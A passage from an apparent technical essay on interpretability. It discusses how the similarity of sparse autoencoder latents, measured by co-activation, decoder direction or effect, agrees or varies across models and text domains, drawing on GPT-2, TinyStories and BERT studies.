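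So if two latents are never active together, their effect similarity is zero. If they are rarely active together, it can be large only if the few inputs that activate both account for much of both latents' effects. A low $J$ is decent evidence against a shared effect if we have some reason to think those inputs account for little of at least one latent's effect. We can at least use SimHash on activation strengths to check whether the two latents' strongest activations coincide.

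This argument assumes that we count a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero, and that we remove it on one token and look only at the output for that token. But language models also pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, so two latents that are never active on the same token can still change the same prediction if we remove them throughout a document.

### How often the measures agree

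The examples in the proofs are artificial, and in trained autoencoders the measures can agree well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They matched latents by decoder direction because it takes less computation than comparing activations, and checked this choice on autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a direction similarity above 0.5, a straight-line fit to direction similarity accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity (R² = 0.87).

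Direction similarity also predicted whether a latent was redundant. Leask and colleagues added latents from the larger autoencoder to the smaller one, one at a time. A latent tended to make the reconstruction more accurate if its direction similarity to its closest counterpart in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. Latents with a higher similarity tended to make it less accurate, because the autoencoder then represented the same information twice. For example, a latent for the phrase "make sure" had no counterpart above about 0.3, and the smaller autoencoder was noticeably less accurate on inputs that activated it.

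This agreement plausibly arises because these autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the total strength of their active latents. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions are always equally active. When each has strength 1, they add 2 to the total, whereas a single latent pointing midway between them could produce the same output with strength 1.41. Training should therefore tend to remove pairs with high activation similarity and low direction similarity. Ordinary neurons have no such penalty, so the agreement may not extend to them.

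Leask and colleagues also got the 0.87 by starting with pairs that write in similar directions and finding that their activations were similar to a predictable degree. With a sketch, we instead start with similar activations and want to know about directions or effects. High activation similarity could still be common among pairs with a direction similarity below 0.5.

The TinyStories autoencoders of Suvorikova and colleagues suggest that latents sometimes activate on the same inputs but have different directions. With a similarity cut-off of 0.7, about 1% of latents counted as shared between two training runs by direction, compared with about 30% by activation. Chance overlap explains part of this gap, because 16 of the 64 latents are active on each token. Two unrelated latents that are each active on a quarter of tokens, with constant strength, have an activation similarity of 0.25 and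 an expected direction similarity of about zero. Even so, most of the latents that had a close match by activation had none by direction.

Neither study compared these measures with effects on the model's output. Li's experiment with image models made that comparison for neuron pairs matched by weights, and fewer than half of the pairs had nearly the same effect on the output. No comparable figure seems to exist for pairs matched by $J$.

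### The same neurons on different text

The activation similarity of two trained latents depends on the text used to measure it, while the similarity of their directions is fixed. Suppose that in a sample of computer code, at least one of the two latents is active on 1,000 tokens and both are active on 900, so $J$ is 0.9. In a sample of legal documents, at least one is again active on 1,000 tokens, but both are active on only 50, so $J$ is 0.05. If we pool the samples, $J$ is 950/2,000, or 0.475, which is far from the value for either kind of text.

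The pooled $J$ is always an average of the separate values, weighted by union count. If the legal sample were ten times as long, the pooled $J$ would fall to 0.13 even though the latents had not changed, so it is worth making a separate MinHash sketch for each kind of text. We can still merge the sketches later if they use the same orderings of all the inputs.

The story topic made a small difference for the TinyStories autoencoders of Suvorikova and colleagues. When latents were compared by activation, two training runs shared 30.9% of them on the animal stories and 28.7% on the family stories. This fits the slightly higher disagreement mentioned earlier between runs on the family stories.

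The topic can change that disagreement in two ways. It can alter how similar the latents' activations are, or how much each latent counts, since the measure gives more weight to latents with larger squared activations. To separate the two, the researchers combined the weights from one topic with the similarities from the other. The weights accounted for 64% of the difference and the similarities for 36%. The topic words themselves explained little of the difference, 78% of which remained when they were left out.

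In larger models the overall difference between topics mostly vanished, but individual matches still changed. One example is a set of five GPT-2 small autoencoders with 3,072 latents each. Average disagreement was almost identical for the two topics. The researchers also estimated how much of a latent's weight goes to particular counterparts in another autoencoder, and 70 of the 120 shares they tested differed significantly between topics. An average over a whole layer can thus look stable while the matches behind it shift. (These shares depend on the latents' weights as well as their similarity, so not every shift means that two latents became more or less alike.)

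The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activate neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

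Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Annotators looked at sets of sentences without knowing whether a set held the ten sentences that most activated one of 25 neurons or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the model's activation space seemed as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

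Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a linear classifier could tell most of them apart. The inputs that produce the strongest activations therefore come from a different region in each dataset and have different topics.

They also checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily as a neuron's activation increases. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs. Only 1.6% showed a steady trend in the same direction in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do have a stable meaning. The study looked at one neuron at a time and didn't measure overlap, but it implies that two neurons that both seem to respond to song titles on Quora may have nothing in common on Wikipedia.

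### Sets of active latents

We can also compare two inputs by the latents they activate. This uses the same table of bits as comparing two latents by the inputs that activate them, but compares columns instead of rows. If latents corresponded neatly to concepts, inputs with similar meanings should activate similar sets of latents.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the latents active on a noun stay active when adjectives come before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active after "yellow", perhaps with a few more for the color. They built 200 sequences with up to five compatible adjectives each and looked only at the latents active on the noun. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the plain noun were no longer active when adjectives were added. This share grew with the number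 of adjectives and often with layer depth.

In a TopK autoencoder, some loss is unavoidable because each newly active latent displaces another. But Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar trends in several types of autoencoder, including one designed to stop specific latents from replacing general ones. In a simplified setting with artificial data, autoencoders that were wide enough mostly kept the original latents.

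The information may not be gone. When the same autoencoder was applied to earlier layers, up to about 60% of the lost latents were active there. At the point of loss, the input to most of these latents was close to zero instead of strongly negative, so their signal seems to have faded rather than been actively suppressed.

Bolik and colleagues also used $J$ between sets of active latents to compare words. It recovered human categories such as "bird" no better than the cosine between the model's ordinary activations did. Within a category, it was essentially uncorrelated with people's judgments of how typical each member is, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

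This instability also affects comparisons between latents. Suppose two latents are always active when a text mentions a shovel without an adjective, but each is inactive on 40% of mentions with an adjective. On mentions without an adjective, their $J$ is 1. On mentions with an adjective, if the latents are inactive independently of each other, both are active 36% of the time and at least one is active 84% of the time, so $J$ falls to 0.43. If they are always inactive together, $J$ stays at 1. The losses that Bolik and colleagues report are averages over whole sets, so they don't show which case is more common.
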